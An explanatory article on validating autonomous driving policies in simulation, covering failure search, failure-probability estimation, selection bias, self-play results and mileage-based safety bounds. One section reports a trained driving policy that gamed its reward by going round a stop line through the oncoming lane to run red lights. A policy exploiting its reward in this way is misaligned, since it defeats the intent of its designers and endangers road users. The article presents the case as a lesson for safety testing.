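# Simulation-based safety validation of autonomous driving policies

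## Driving policies, simulators and the questions validation asks

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that drives itself for some or all of a trip. Its driving policy is the program that controls how it moves from moment to moment. Today that program is usually a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Safety validation means finding out whether a finished policy behaves as people need it to, both before and after release. Much of this work takes place in simulation, a computer model of roads, weather and other road users in which the policy can crash without hurting anyone.

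Serious failures are rare, and staging them on a real street is dangerous, so developers do much of their safety testing in simulation. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars have covered more than 200 million miles on public roads with no human driving, and its software has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

### What goes into a policy and what comes out

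A typical policy takes in images from six to eight cameras around the vehicle, often a point cloud from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. Many policies also take a route command. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs that accept the command as an ordinary sentence. Some networks output steering, throttle and brake values directly. Others output a planned path, which is a list of points that the vehicle should reach at set times over the next few seconds.

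Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, give a clear example of the planned-path design. Their network turns camera images, the vehicle's state and a navigation command into a series of positions and headings. A separate controller converts the path into control actions, the vehicle carries out only the first of them, and the network then plans afresh from the next images. (Papers on planners tend to call the planned path a "trajectory". In work on validation, a trajectory is the record of what happened over a whole drive.)

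The policy is one part of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Its share of the system depends on the design. In an older, modular ADS, separate programs detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a route around them. Hu and colleagues point out that a detection error passes to the later programs and can grow along the way. An end-to-end design replaces these programs with a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path.

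Engineers disagree about how far to take this. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network is a black box whose failures are hard to understand, and it adds a separate onboard program that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the argument as a criticism of competitors, who increasingly rely on single networks, so it is hardly disinterested. It does matter to a tester, though. A policy with such a check behind it and the same policy without one are different things to test, and can fail at different rates. (Waymo calls the onboard check a "validation layer", but it works during the drive, on one path at a time. Policy validation is a judgement about the policy as a whole.)

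### How engineers train a policy

Training usually starts with imitation. Engineers collect a large number N of pairs, each consisting of an observation oᵢ (what the sensors recorded) and a target yᵢ (what an expert driver did next). They then adjust the network's internal weights, θ, to make this average as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here π_θ(oᵢ) is the network's output for that observation and L measures how far it is from the expert's. Rowe and colleagues describe this as still the dominant method. Its weakness is that errors build up once the policy drives for itself. A slight drift from the centre of the lane leads to a view that the expert's recordings hardly contain, the next output is a little worse, and the car can end up off the road. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that two paths can be equally close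 to the expert's even though one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

Many developers therefore follow imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy drives in a simulator where its actions change what happens next, a reward function scores the result for collisions, progress and comfort, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a loop. Rowe and colleagues go further by not using recordings of human driving as a training target. They first train a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning in a simple simulated world where copies of the policy drive all the vehicles, then train a camera-based policy to match the teacher. These methods are all forms of policy optimisation, which means they raise a policy's score, and a policy with a high score is not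 necessarily safe.

### States, actions and trajectories

Reinforcement learning and simulation-based validation both use the Markov decision process. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) define its parts in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and these translate to driving as follows.

- The **state**, s, is everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next: where each road user is, how fast each is moving, what colour the traffic light is.
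- The **action**, a, is what the vehicle does in one time step. The policy π supplies it: a = π(s).
- The **transition model**, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the vehicle takes action a in state s. This is where the model of traffic sits.
- The **reward**, R(s, a), is a number that scores each step.

Writing a = π(s) simplifies slightly, because a real policy acts on sensor data rather than the full state. For example, the state includes a child hidden behind a parked van, even though the camera can't see the child. Lee and colleagues cover such cases with a "partially observable" version of the process, in which the policy has access only to the history of observations.

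Run the policy through the model and the result is a trajectory, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …). Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter, give its probability as

P(τ) = b(s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where b(s₁) is the probability of starting in state s₁. So the formula takes the chance that the drive begins in this way, multiplies it by the chance that the world responds to the first action in this way, and carries on to the end of the drive. Plain multiplication works because each state, by definition, already contains everything relevant from the past. The reward plays no part. The policy enters only through the actions (if it chose them partly at random, each choice would add a factor of its own).

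Any exact trajectory is very improbable. For ten minutes of driving in steps of a tenth of a second, P(τ) is the product of about 6,000 factors, most of them below one. P(τ) is useful for comparing trajectories, such as finding which of two simulated crashes is more likely under the traffic model.

Testers often write the same product in terms of disturbances. A disturbance, x, is anything the tester can vary in the environment, and the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. If all randomness after the start of a simulation comes from disturbances, each step has the same probability as the disturbance that causes it. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) therefore replaces the transition probabilities in the product with p(x₁), p(x₂) and so on. This is useful because the tester holds the policy and the simulator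 fixed and chooses only the disturbances.

### The pedestrian example

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) past a row of parked vans. A pedestrian steps out from behind one of them and stays in the car's path. The policy reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the car stands still. The distance this takes has two parts:

- reaction: 12 × 0.5 = 6 m
- braking: 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 m

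The car needs 18 m. If the pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead, the trajectory looks like this, in half-second steps:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap to pedestrian (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50 | none yet |
| 0.5 | 12 | 44 | brake |
| 1.0 | 9 | 38.75 | brake |
| 1.5 | 6 | 35 | brake |
| 2.0 | 3 | 32.75 | brake |
| 2.5 | 0 | 32 | stay still |

The first three columns make up the state. The state has to include time because, at 12 m/s, the policy does nothing at first and brakes half a second later. Without time, those two moments would differ only in the gap.

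Suppose the step-out distance D now varies, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 m and a standard deviation of 8 m. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. D is the only disturbance, and it acts only at the start. Everything after that is fixed, so every transition factor in the trajectory formula equals 1 and the trajectory's probability equals b(s₁). Strictly, this is a probability density, because D is continuous.

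The car fails when D is below 18 m. To get the probability, count how many standard deviations 18 m lies from the mean:

z = (18 − 50) / 8 = −4

A normal variable falls more than four standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.0000317, which here means about one collision in 31,600 step-outs. Converting this to a rate per mile or per trip would require knowing how often people step out in front of the car.

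### Verification, validation and evaluation

The calculation cannot settle whether 3.2 in 100,000 is good enough, and the standard definitions help to explain why. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate. Herrmann, in lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh, describes verification as building the function correctly and validation as building the correct function. Evaluation is narrower than either and means computing a number for a policy under a given model, such as its average reward or collision probability.

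In the pedestrian example, an engineer verifies the car by confirming on a test track that it brakes at 6 m/s² within half a second, as the specification requires. The figure of 3.2 in 100,000 is an evaluation. Validation uses both, but a car could meet its whole specification and still be unsuitable for the road outside a primary school. Validation therefore also involves judging whether people on this street really step out at distances like these, and whether stopping 10 cm from somebody's knees is acceptable.

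Formal verification is a stronger activity that proves mathematically that a system stays safe under every possible disturbance. Corso and colleagues leave it out of their survey. They note that proofs exist for small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for the techniques. Testers mostly have to treat a large driving policy as a black box, feeding in situations and recording what comes out. Such testing can find failures, but it can't prove that none are left in a system this complex.

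### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks. They write f(x) for the drive that results from a sequence of disturbances x, and ψ for the safety requirement. A failure is any x for which f(x) violates ψ.

**Falsification** is the search for any failure. In the pedestrian example, D = 10 m produces one, because the car has only 4 m left for braking and hits the pedestrian at nearly 10 m/s. Such a result helps whoever has to repair the policy, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens, and the failure may be irrelevant. As Lee and colleagues observe, an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause an unavoidable crash. A search that accepts any failure may return many crashes like this.

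**Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the failure with the highest probability, the x that maximises p(x) among those that violate ψ. The bell curve rises from 0 to 50 m, so the most likely failing distance is just under 18 m, where the density is about 90 times what it is at 10 m. At that distance, the car has almost stopped when it hits the pedestrian. The most likely failure is therefore the mildest one in this example, and a team that looked only at this result would underestimate how severe its car's collisions can be.

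**Failure probability estimation** is the task of finding how likely the policy is to fail in any way at all:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}]

The term in brackets equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from the traffic model. This average is the failure probability, which is 3.2 in 100,000 in the pedestrian example. Corso and colleagues single out estimating it as important for acceptance and certification. Finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate this probability, because two policies can share the same most likely failure while one has many more ways to fail.

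A few lines of arithmetic complete all three tasks when there is only one pedestrian and one random number. Real failures result from long sequences of actions by several road users, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the length of the drive. Many of the methods now used on cars came from aviation, where researchers faced this problem early. Lee and colleagues developed their method while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system that airliners carry. They ran prototypes through simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, searched for the most likely near-collisions, and reported their findings to the development team. The first aircraft results appeared in 2015, and in 2018 researchers applied the approach to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

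The three tasks are in large part one research group's way of dividing up the field. Kochenderfer co-wrote the aircraft study, the survey by Corso and colleagues, and the chapter with the trajectory formula, and has since written a textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation*, with Katz and colleagues.

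## Why optimising a policy does not validate it

On paper, the difference between optimising a policy and validating it can disappear. *Policy Validation* shows that many safety measures have the same mathematical form as the total reward in reinforcement learning. Let f_step(s, a) be 1 if the car hits somebody in a given time step and 0 otherwise, and let the drive end at the first collision. The sum of f_step over the drive is then 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there wasn't, so the average of that sum is the collision probability:

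f(π) = E[f_step(s₁, a₁) + f_step(s₂, a₂) + …]

With the reward in place of f_step, this is the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, and the same algorithms compute both. An engineer could therefore set the reward to −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and one calculation would produce the safest possible policy and its failure probability. It isn't obvious what a separate validation team would have left to do.

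The chapter comes close to doing this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. The state consists of the height difference between two aircraft, the vertical speed of one of them, the last advice its pilot received and the number of seconds until the aircraft meet. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the encounter, finds the best policy. A similar calculation then gives the collision probability from every starting state. But the reward subtracts 0.01 for each change of advice as well as 1 for a collision. A hundred changes therefore lower the score as much as one collision, and the policy with the best score isn't necessarily the one with the fewest collisions. Rewards for driving policies also need terms besides collisions, because a policy that loses points only for collisions can get a perfect score by staying parked.

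The argument is mathematically correct, and validation needs no special kind of calculation, but the argument depends on four conditions. The reward has to express the actual requirement, and the traffic model has to match real traffic. The score has to come from drives that were not used to choose the policy, and the average has to be precise enough to reflect rare crashes. For driving policies, each of these conditions tends to fail.

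### What the reward leaves out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies that they hope to use one day on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward subtracted points whenever a car crossed a stop line while the light was red. On their map, each stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and drive through the red light without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the policy earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

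The team found this behaviour by running the policy in CARLA, an open-source city-driving simulator, and watching recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 16% of them, or roughly 18, were of this kind. In the rest, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction, while the training simulator doesn't. The separate test therefore exposed a dangerous behaviour, but it also produced about five times as many alarms from the mismatch between the two definitions, and someone had to review them all.

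Other gaps were behaviours the reward left out, such as giving way to pedestrians. In 64 constructed scenes with a person waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39%. When the person was already walking, it gave way in 85% of scenes, mostly by driving over the crosswalk behind them, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. A collision penalty is zero whether the car stops for a pedestrian or narrowly misses one.

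Writing a better reward does not remove the need for validation. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red, which would presumably close this loophole. They also say that they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, and until somebody does, no reward term can cover yielding. More importantly, the team could repair the reward only because people had already done some validation by comparing the policy's behaviour with traffic law instead of with the reward.

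A subtler case appears in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). As in most reinforcement learning, training gave later rewards less weight than earlier ones. If a red light lasts long enough, the loss from arriving late outweighs the penalty for driving through it, so the team kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. This seems to have worked, because they report that the policy waited at much longer lights in later tests. But the reward never included the rule that a driver waits for as long as the light is red. The engineers got the behaviour they wanted by keeping the policy out of situations in which breaking that rule earns more reward than following it, and a tester has good reason to look for those situations.

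### Fitting the errors of a model

Even with a perfect reward, a policy is optimal only for the model in which it trained, and optimisation tends to exploit that model's errors.

In the pedestrian example, the original policy starts to brake at a gap of 44 m and needs 12 m to stop. A second policy, whose reward includes a bonus for keeping up speed, could wait until the gap is 13 m and still stop with a metre to spare. In the model neither policy hits the pedestrian, and the second scores higher. On a wet road where the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6, the first policy stops with 26 m to spare, while the second hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s. By training harder on the dry-road model, the engineers have removed the margin that would have covered the model's error.

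*Policy Validation* describes a similar mismatch in its aircraft example. It optimises the policy for a vertical acceleration limit of 1 m/s², then evaluates the same policy with other limits. At 0.25 m/s², the policy performs poorly from some starting states because the aircraft takes longer to reach the vertical speed it needs. At 1.25 m/s², it is slightly safer than planned.

A rough calculation shows why the two errors have such unequal effects. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at the same height as the intruder, and its pilot is told to climb 20 seconds before the two would meet. The aircraft can climb at up to 5 m/s. With the planning model's acceleration limit of 1 m/s², it gains 87.5 m. A limit of 1.25 m/s² increases the gain to only 90 m, but a limit of 0.25 m/s² reduces it to 50 m, and the chapter counts anything within 50 m as a collision. An evaluation that used the planning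 model's limit would not have revealed the problem.

The chapter recommends a simple model for planning and, for evaluation, a model as complex as the tester can justify. Planning takes more computation because an optimiser has to run its model repeatedly as the policy changes, whereas an evaluation only has to run a finished policy. A simple planning model also reduces the risk of overfitting, since the policy can come to depend on any detail in the model, and some of those details will be wrong. Errors in the evaluation model can still distort the result, but the policy cannot adapt to them because it stays fixed during evaluation.

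A similar problem arose in early experiments in Tartu, where cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real tyre would allow because the simulator placed no limit on grip. The team added a limit and also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the policy access to the values. Policies trained without this variation made almost no progress in CARLA, where a car responds to its controls in a more complicated way.

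Engineers can also build doubt about the model into the optimisation itself. In robust dynamic programming, they supply several models, T₁ to Tₙ, and at every step the algorithm picks the action with the best expected outcome under whichever model is worst for it. This would help the aircraft a good deal if one of the models had a limit of 0.25 m/s². If the lowest were 0.5, the resulting policy would be more cautious than before and its behaviour at 0.25 would remain unknown. Somebody still has to test outside the list. (How to tell whether the evaluation model itself resembles the road is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

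### Picking the best of twenty

Even with a perfect reward and a perfect model, choosing a policy by its test results can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a team has trained 20 policies and doesn't know that each fails once in every 1,000 drives on average. It gives each policy 1,000 simulated test drives and keeps the one with the fewest failures.

The chance that any one policy gets through 1,000 drives without a failure is

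0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about seven of the 20 should finish with a clean record. The chance that none does is 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The team will almost certainly have a policy with no failures in 1,000 drives, and it will look like the product of good engineering. In fact it is no better than the other 19. Give it 3,000 fresh drives and at least one failure will appear with 95% probability, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

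This can happen without anyone cheating, because routine development involves many small selections of this kind. Developers save copies of a policy at many points in training, try different reward weights and random seeds, and continue with whichever copy did best.

Choosing a policy by its test results is sensible when the policies really differ, because the winner will on average be better than the rest. However, its winning score should not also be used as an estimate of its failure rate. Larger tests reduce the chance that a policy gets a clean record by luck. With 10,000 drives each, a policy that fails once in 1,000 has practically no chance of one, but policies that fail less often still can. The car in the pedestrian example fails in 3.2 of every 100,000 step-outs, and it would get through 10,000 of them without a collision 73% of the time. The dependable remedy is to test the chosen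 policy on drives that nobody has used for training or selection. Once developers use the results to change the policy, they need a new set of drives to test it.

### Failures too rare to move the average

Rarity also causes trouble inside the reward. Suppose the engineers in the pedestrian example want a smoother ride and subtract 0.01 from the reward for every m/s² of braking. They subtract 10 for a collision. They compare the original policy, which brakes at 6 m/s², with a gentler one that brakes at 4.5 m/s² and reacts just as quickly. (The reward numbers are as invented as the rest of the example.)

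| | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 4.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 18 m | 22 m |
| Collisions per 100,000 step-outs | 3.2 | 23 |
| Average penalty for braking | 0.0600 | 0.0450 |
| Average penalty for collisions | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |
| Total penalty | 0.0603 | 0.0473 |

The gentler policy hits seven times as many people and gets the better score. Collisions account for about a twentieth of its total penalty.

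The engineers could correct the objective by raising the penalty for a collision. Above about 75, the harder-braking policy has the better true average. But the developers of a large driving policy don't know its true average and have to estimate it from a limited number of simulated drives. In a test of 1,000 step-outs, the gentler policy has no collisions 79% of the time. Whenever that happens, it scores higher than the harder-braking policy however large the penalty is, because it has no collisions to penalise.

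In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this can be for learned policies. The work is eight years old and its two tasks were simple. In one, the policy drove a car with no other traffic in TORCS, a racing simulator. Only the shape of the track varied, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, the policy had to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over. For each task, the team tested five trained agents and worked out the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

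| | Random testing (median agent) | Guided testing (median agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

The humanoid agents had trained for a little under 300,000 episodes. A random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the median agent fail even once, so testing would take longer than training. Most teams would stop sooner, with no failures on record, and conclude that the agent doesn't fall.

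The guided method used training data that developers normally throw away. Partly trained agents fail often, and Uesato and colleagues recorded each training episode's starting situation, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed. They used these records to train a second network to predict the chance of failure from a given starting situation. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of situations at random, ran only the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

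The method assumes that a strong agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors, only less often. The network only has to rank situations correctly by how likely the agent is to fail, because estimating the failure rate accurately would be nearly impossible with so few examples from the finished agent. The ranking holds, for example, if sharp bends are the hardest part of the track both early in training and at the end.

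Using the failures of weaker policies to guide testing works poorly when an agent acquires a new way to fail as it improves. The Tartu example of using the oncoming lane to get round a stop line may be such a case, since a policy presumably has to drive fairly well before it can do that. A tester relying on records of weaker policies would look elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also tried repeating every situation that had caused a failure in training. This beat random testing for most of the humanoid agents, but it found no failures in one of them, because that agent had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in general.

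In a further experiment, they compared 50 humanoid policies saved at intervals during training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so a team would have had no basis for choosing among those 36, although some were much safer than others. Guided testing, which used importance sampling to turn its results into failure rates, led to a policy more than three times as robust.

The argument from cost has weakened since 2018, at least for simple simulators. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a system that simulates a million kilometres of driving for under $5 during training. Their policy had one incident in about 3 million km. The test used much finer time steps than training, but finding a single incident by brute force should still cost less than $100. Simulators that render realistic camera images are far slower, so brute force remains expensive with them. Where brute force is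 affordable, the remaining doubt is whether the incident rate is informative about driving outside the simulator.

### Self-play and the 17.5-year figure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, further than anyone before them. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The training used no human driving data. In the best-known result, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents.

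This figure comes from the training simulator, in an easier setting. The team removed the random noise from the cars' movements, replaced the erratic traffic lights with ordinary ones, and let the policy make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. It also gave every driver the settings for cautious driving, whereas in training each driver has its own random reward weights, so some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The result therefore describes how safely 50 careful copies of the same driver share the road. The paper compares it with the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but human drivers reached that average in traffic where drivers differ from one another.

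The same policy also went through three outside test beds without any further training, and these results deserve more weight.

| Test bed | Other road users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow, easier setting | Careful copies of the policy | One incident per 3 million km |
| CARLA, three benchmarks | Rule-based cars, scripted hazards | Scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars, replayed pedestrians | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
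| Waymax | Rule-based cars on recorded routes | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios |

On all three outside test beds the policy beat the best earlier systems, several of which had been built for that one benchmark. This is strong evidence that self-play produces skills that aren't limited to one simulator, but weaker evidence about safety. Training used altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so those roads weren't entirely new, and in CARLA the policy received exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data. The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each and total about 98 hours of driving. The paper classes five of the 187 collisions there as avoidable and the policy's fault, or one in about 20 hours. That isn't a rate for ordinary driving, because the clips are short and feature merges, difficult turns and pedestrians, but the interval is still far shorter than 17.5 years.

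Waymax's raw collision rate also can't distinguish a policy that fails once in 10,000 scenarios from one that fails once in a million. Replaying the original human drives produces collisions in 0.61% of scenarios, a higher rate than the policy's 0.43%. The human drivers can hardly have crashed that often, so much of the 0.61% is probably error in the recorded data, which is large enough to hide the difference between two such low failure rates.

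Later work shows more clearly how much worse self-play policies can perform in traffic that isn't made up of their own copies. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies and counted the collisions that were the policy's fault. The policies caused almost none among copies of themselves, but the rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close this gap, and a more detailed reward widened it. On nuPlan, the self-play policy scored 67, while a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scored 92. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had reported 93.8 on the same benchmark, less than two points above the rule-based planner.

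Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap, because the policy meets many styles of driver during training. That seems plausible, though Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers, so the assessment is not fully independent. The variety is also limited. According to *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rules of motion, all road users in Gigaflow share the same vehicle model and get their destinations in the same way. A simulated pedestrian is in effect a very small, nimble vehicle that can't step sideways, which matters if the danger is someone stepping out from behind a van. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the broader concern that policies which only maximise reward may behave in ways that people can't predict, and so fail to coordinate with them safely.

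The Tartu project comes closest to an outside attempt at Gigaflow's method. Its policies scored about 30 on the CARLA benchmark, while Gigaflow's scored 93. The gap doesn't refute Gigaflow's result, because Tartu's networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on a different map, and the team wasn't trying to match the scores. But it does suggest that success depends on details of the training, so testers can infer little about one self-play policy from another's good result.

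Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that all their work took place in simulation, that it largely left out perception, and that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy to real vehicles. Rowe and colleagues have since added perception by training self-play policies on camera images, which they tested in their own simulator and on two outside benchmarks, HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2. They report a 60% relative gain from self-play on HUGSIM. In their training, however, pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements, so they do not react to the car.

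### Would safe reinforcement learning be enough?

Perhaps the fault lies with ordinary reinforcement learning, which throws safety and comfort into a single score. Safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods that treat safety separately. In the constrained version, the engineer sets a limit d and asks for the policy that maximises

E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where the cost can be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. No amount of comfort can then pay for a collision rate above the limit. In the braking example, a limit of 10 collisions per 100,000 step-outs rules out the gentler policy, which has 23, and nobody has to work out that a collision should cost more than 75 points. This is a real improvement, and it deals with part of the trouble over rewards.

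Adding the constraint leaves the other conditions unchanged. The optimiser checks the constraint in the training model, and the same engineers usually write both the reward and the cost. Suppose the original policy has 3.2 collisions per 100,000, comfortably within the limit, on the assumption that step-out distances have a standard deviation of 8 m. If the real figure on this street is 10 m, then 18 m lies only 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the collision rate is 69 per 100,000, almost seven times the limit. The optimiser would wrongly certify this policy even though it had worked as intended. Sampling is also a problem when collisions are rare, because the optimiser will treat the constraint as satisfied if its training runs contain no collisions.

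Uesato and colleagues noted in 2018 that methods of this kind typically rely on detailed knowledge of how the environment behaves, or on assumptions about the accuracy of a learned model. They described adversarial testing as a way to check such assumptions. Keeping these two roles separate still seems right. A constraint makes a policy more likely to pass validation and gives the tester a precise claim to test, but it can't supply the evidence that the claim is true.

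### What independent testers add

In principle, one careful team could do everything described so far, including writing its requirements separately from its reward, building a second model and holding out 3,000 drives. The main reason to have different people validate the policy is that some decisions require judgement as well as calculation.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 20% of the infractions they recorded in CARLA to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car's attempts to avoid them. They class these infractions as limitations of the benchmark and argue that preventing such collisions would take drastic overfitting to this type of scenario. They may well be right, and they published videos of every infraction so that others can check. But the pedestrian example also involves someone who suddenly steps out, and a tester with no stake in the score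 might ask whether the car should have been going more slowly past the parked vans. Such a tester might also question the 182 Waymax collisions that the team judged to be unavoidable or somebody else's fault. The people who made these judgements had built the policy, and each judgement improves its result.

An independent team can also keep the fresh drives hidden from the developers and report only what they need to know. Developers who can see the test scenarios will tend to fix whatever fails in them, even with no intention of gaming the test, and after a few rounds the policy has in effect trained on those scenarios.

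Outside testers may still use the developer's model, however. If they run the developer's simulator with the developer's simulated traffic, they will get the same 3.2 collisions per 100,000 and miss the same street where the spread is 10 m. To find that error, they need their own measurements of how far ahead of cars pedestrians step out.

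## What miles driven on the road can prove

Testers on public roads don't need to model traffic, including how far ahead of a car pedestrians step out, because the traffic is real. Anyone who knows how many crashes a fleet has had and how many miles it has driven can calculate its crash rate. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before it has enough data to estimate their rate reliably.

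### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability F in any given mile, and that this probability is the same for every mile and doesn't depend on what happened in the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest F that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

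When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, which leaves

F ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were any higher, a record this long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/n is a limit and not an estimate.

The formula works for step-outs as well as for miles. The car in the pedestrian example has 3.2 collisions per 100,000 step-outs. A tester who didn't know this rate would need about 95,000 step-outs without a collision to show that it is no higher. The car would pass that test only 5% of the time, because it averages three collisions over that many step-outs. A car is likely to pass only if its collision rate is much lower than the limit being tested.

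*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an autonomous fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

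The American death rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen. For 2025, the latest full year, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, puts it at 1.10, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), and that would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year. Estimates also differ by source. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the same six months, which makes the distance 267 million miles.

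All these distances assume that nobody dies during the test. After one death the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. After two deaths it needs 572 million.

### Proving an improvement

Most people would want an autonomous car to be safer than a human driver, and proving a modest improvement takes far more driving. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate, 20% lower. Over n miles, human drivers would cause λ₀n deaths on average and the fleet λn. Counts of rare events vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average. For 95% confidence, the gap between the two averages has to be about 1.645 of these standard deviations:

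(λ₀ − λ) × n = 1.645 × √(λn)

n = λ × (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ))²

With the 2025 death rate, n is 4.9 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 54 deaths and the fleet 43. There is still only a 50% chance of proving that the fleet is safer, because half the time its death count will be above its own average. To raise this chance to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, and the distance becomes 11.2 billion miles.

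Proving a 20% improvement therefore takes 18 times as many miles as the zero-failure test at even odds, and 41 times as many at 80%. These ratios are the same whatever the human death rate. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous". Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common, as their figures for 2013 show:

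| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% lower rate (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) name the general problem in the title of their paper, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are rare, and they can arise in an enormous number of ways because the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby vary. Almost all the data from ordinary driving therefore contain very little information about them. Engineers often call this the "long tail", but Liu and Feng argue that the essential features are the rarity of the events and the complexity of the situations, not the shape of the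 probability distribution.

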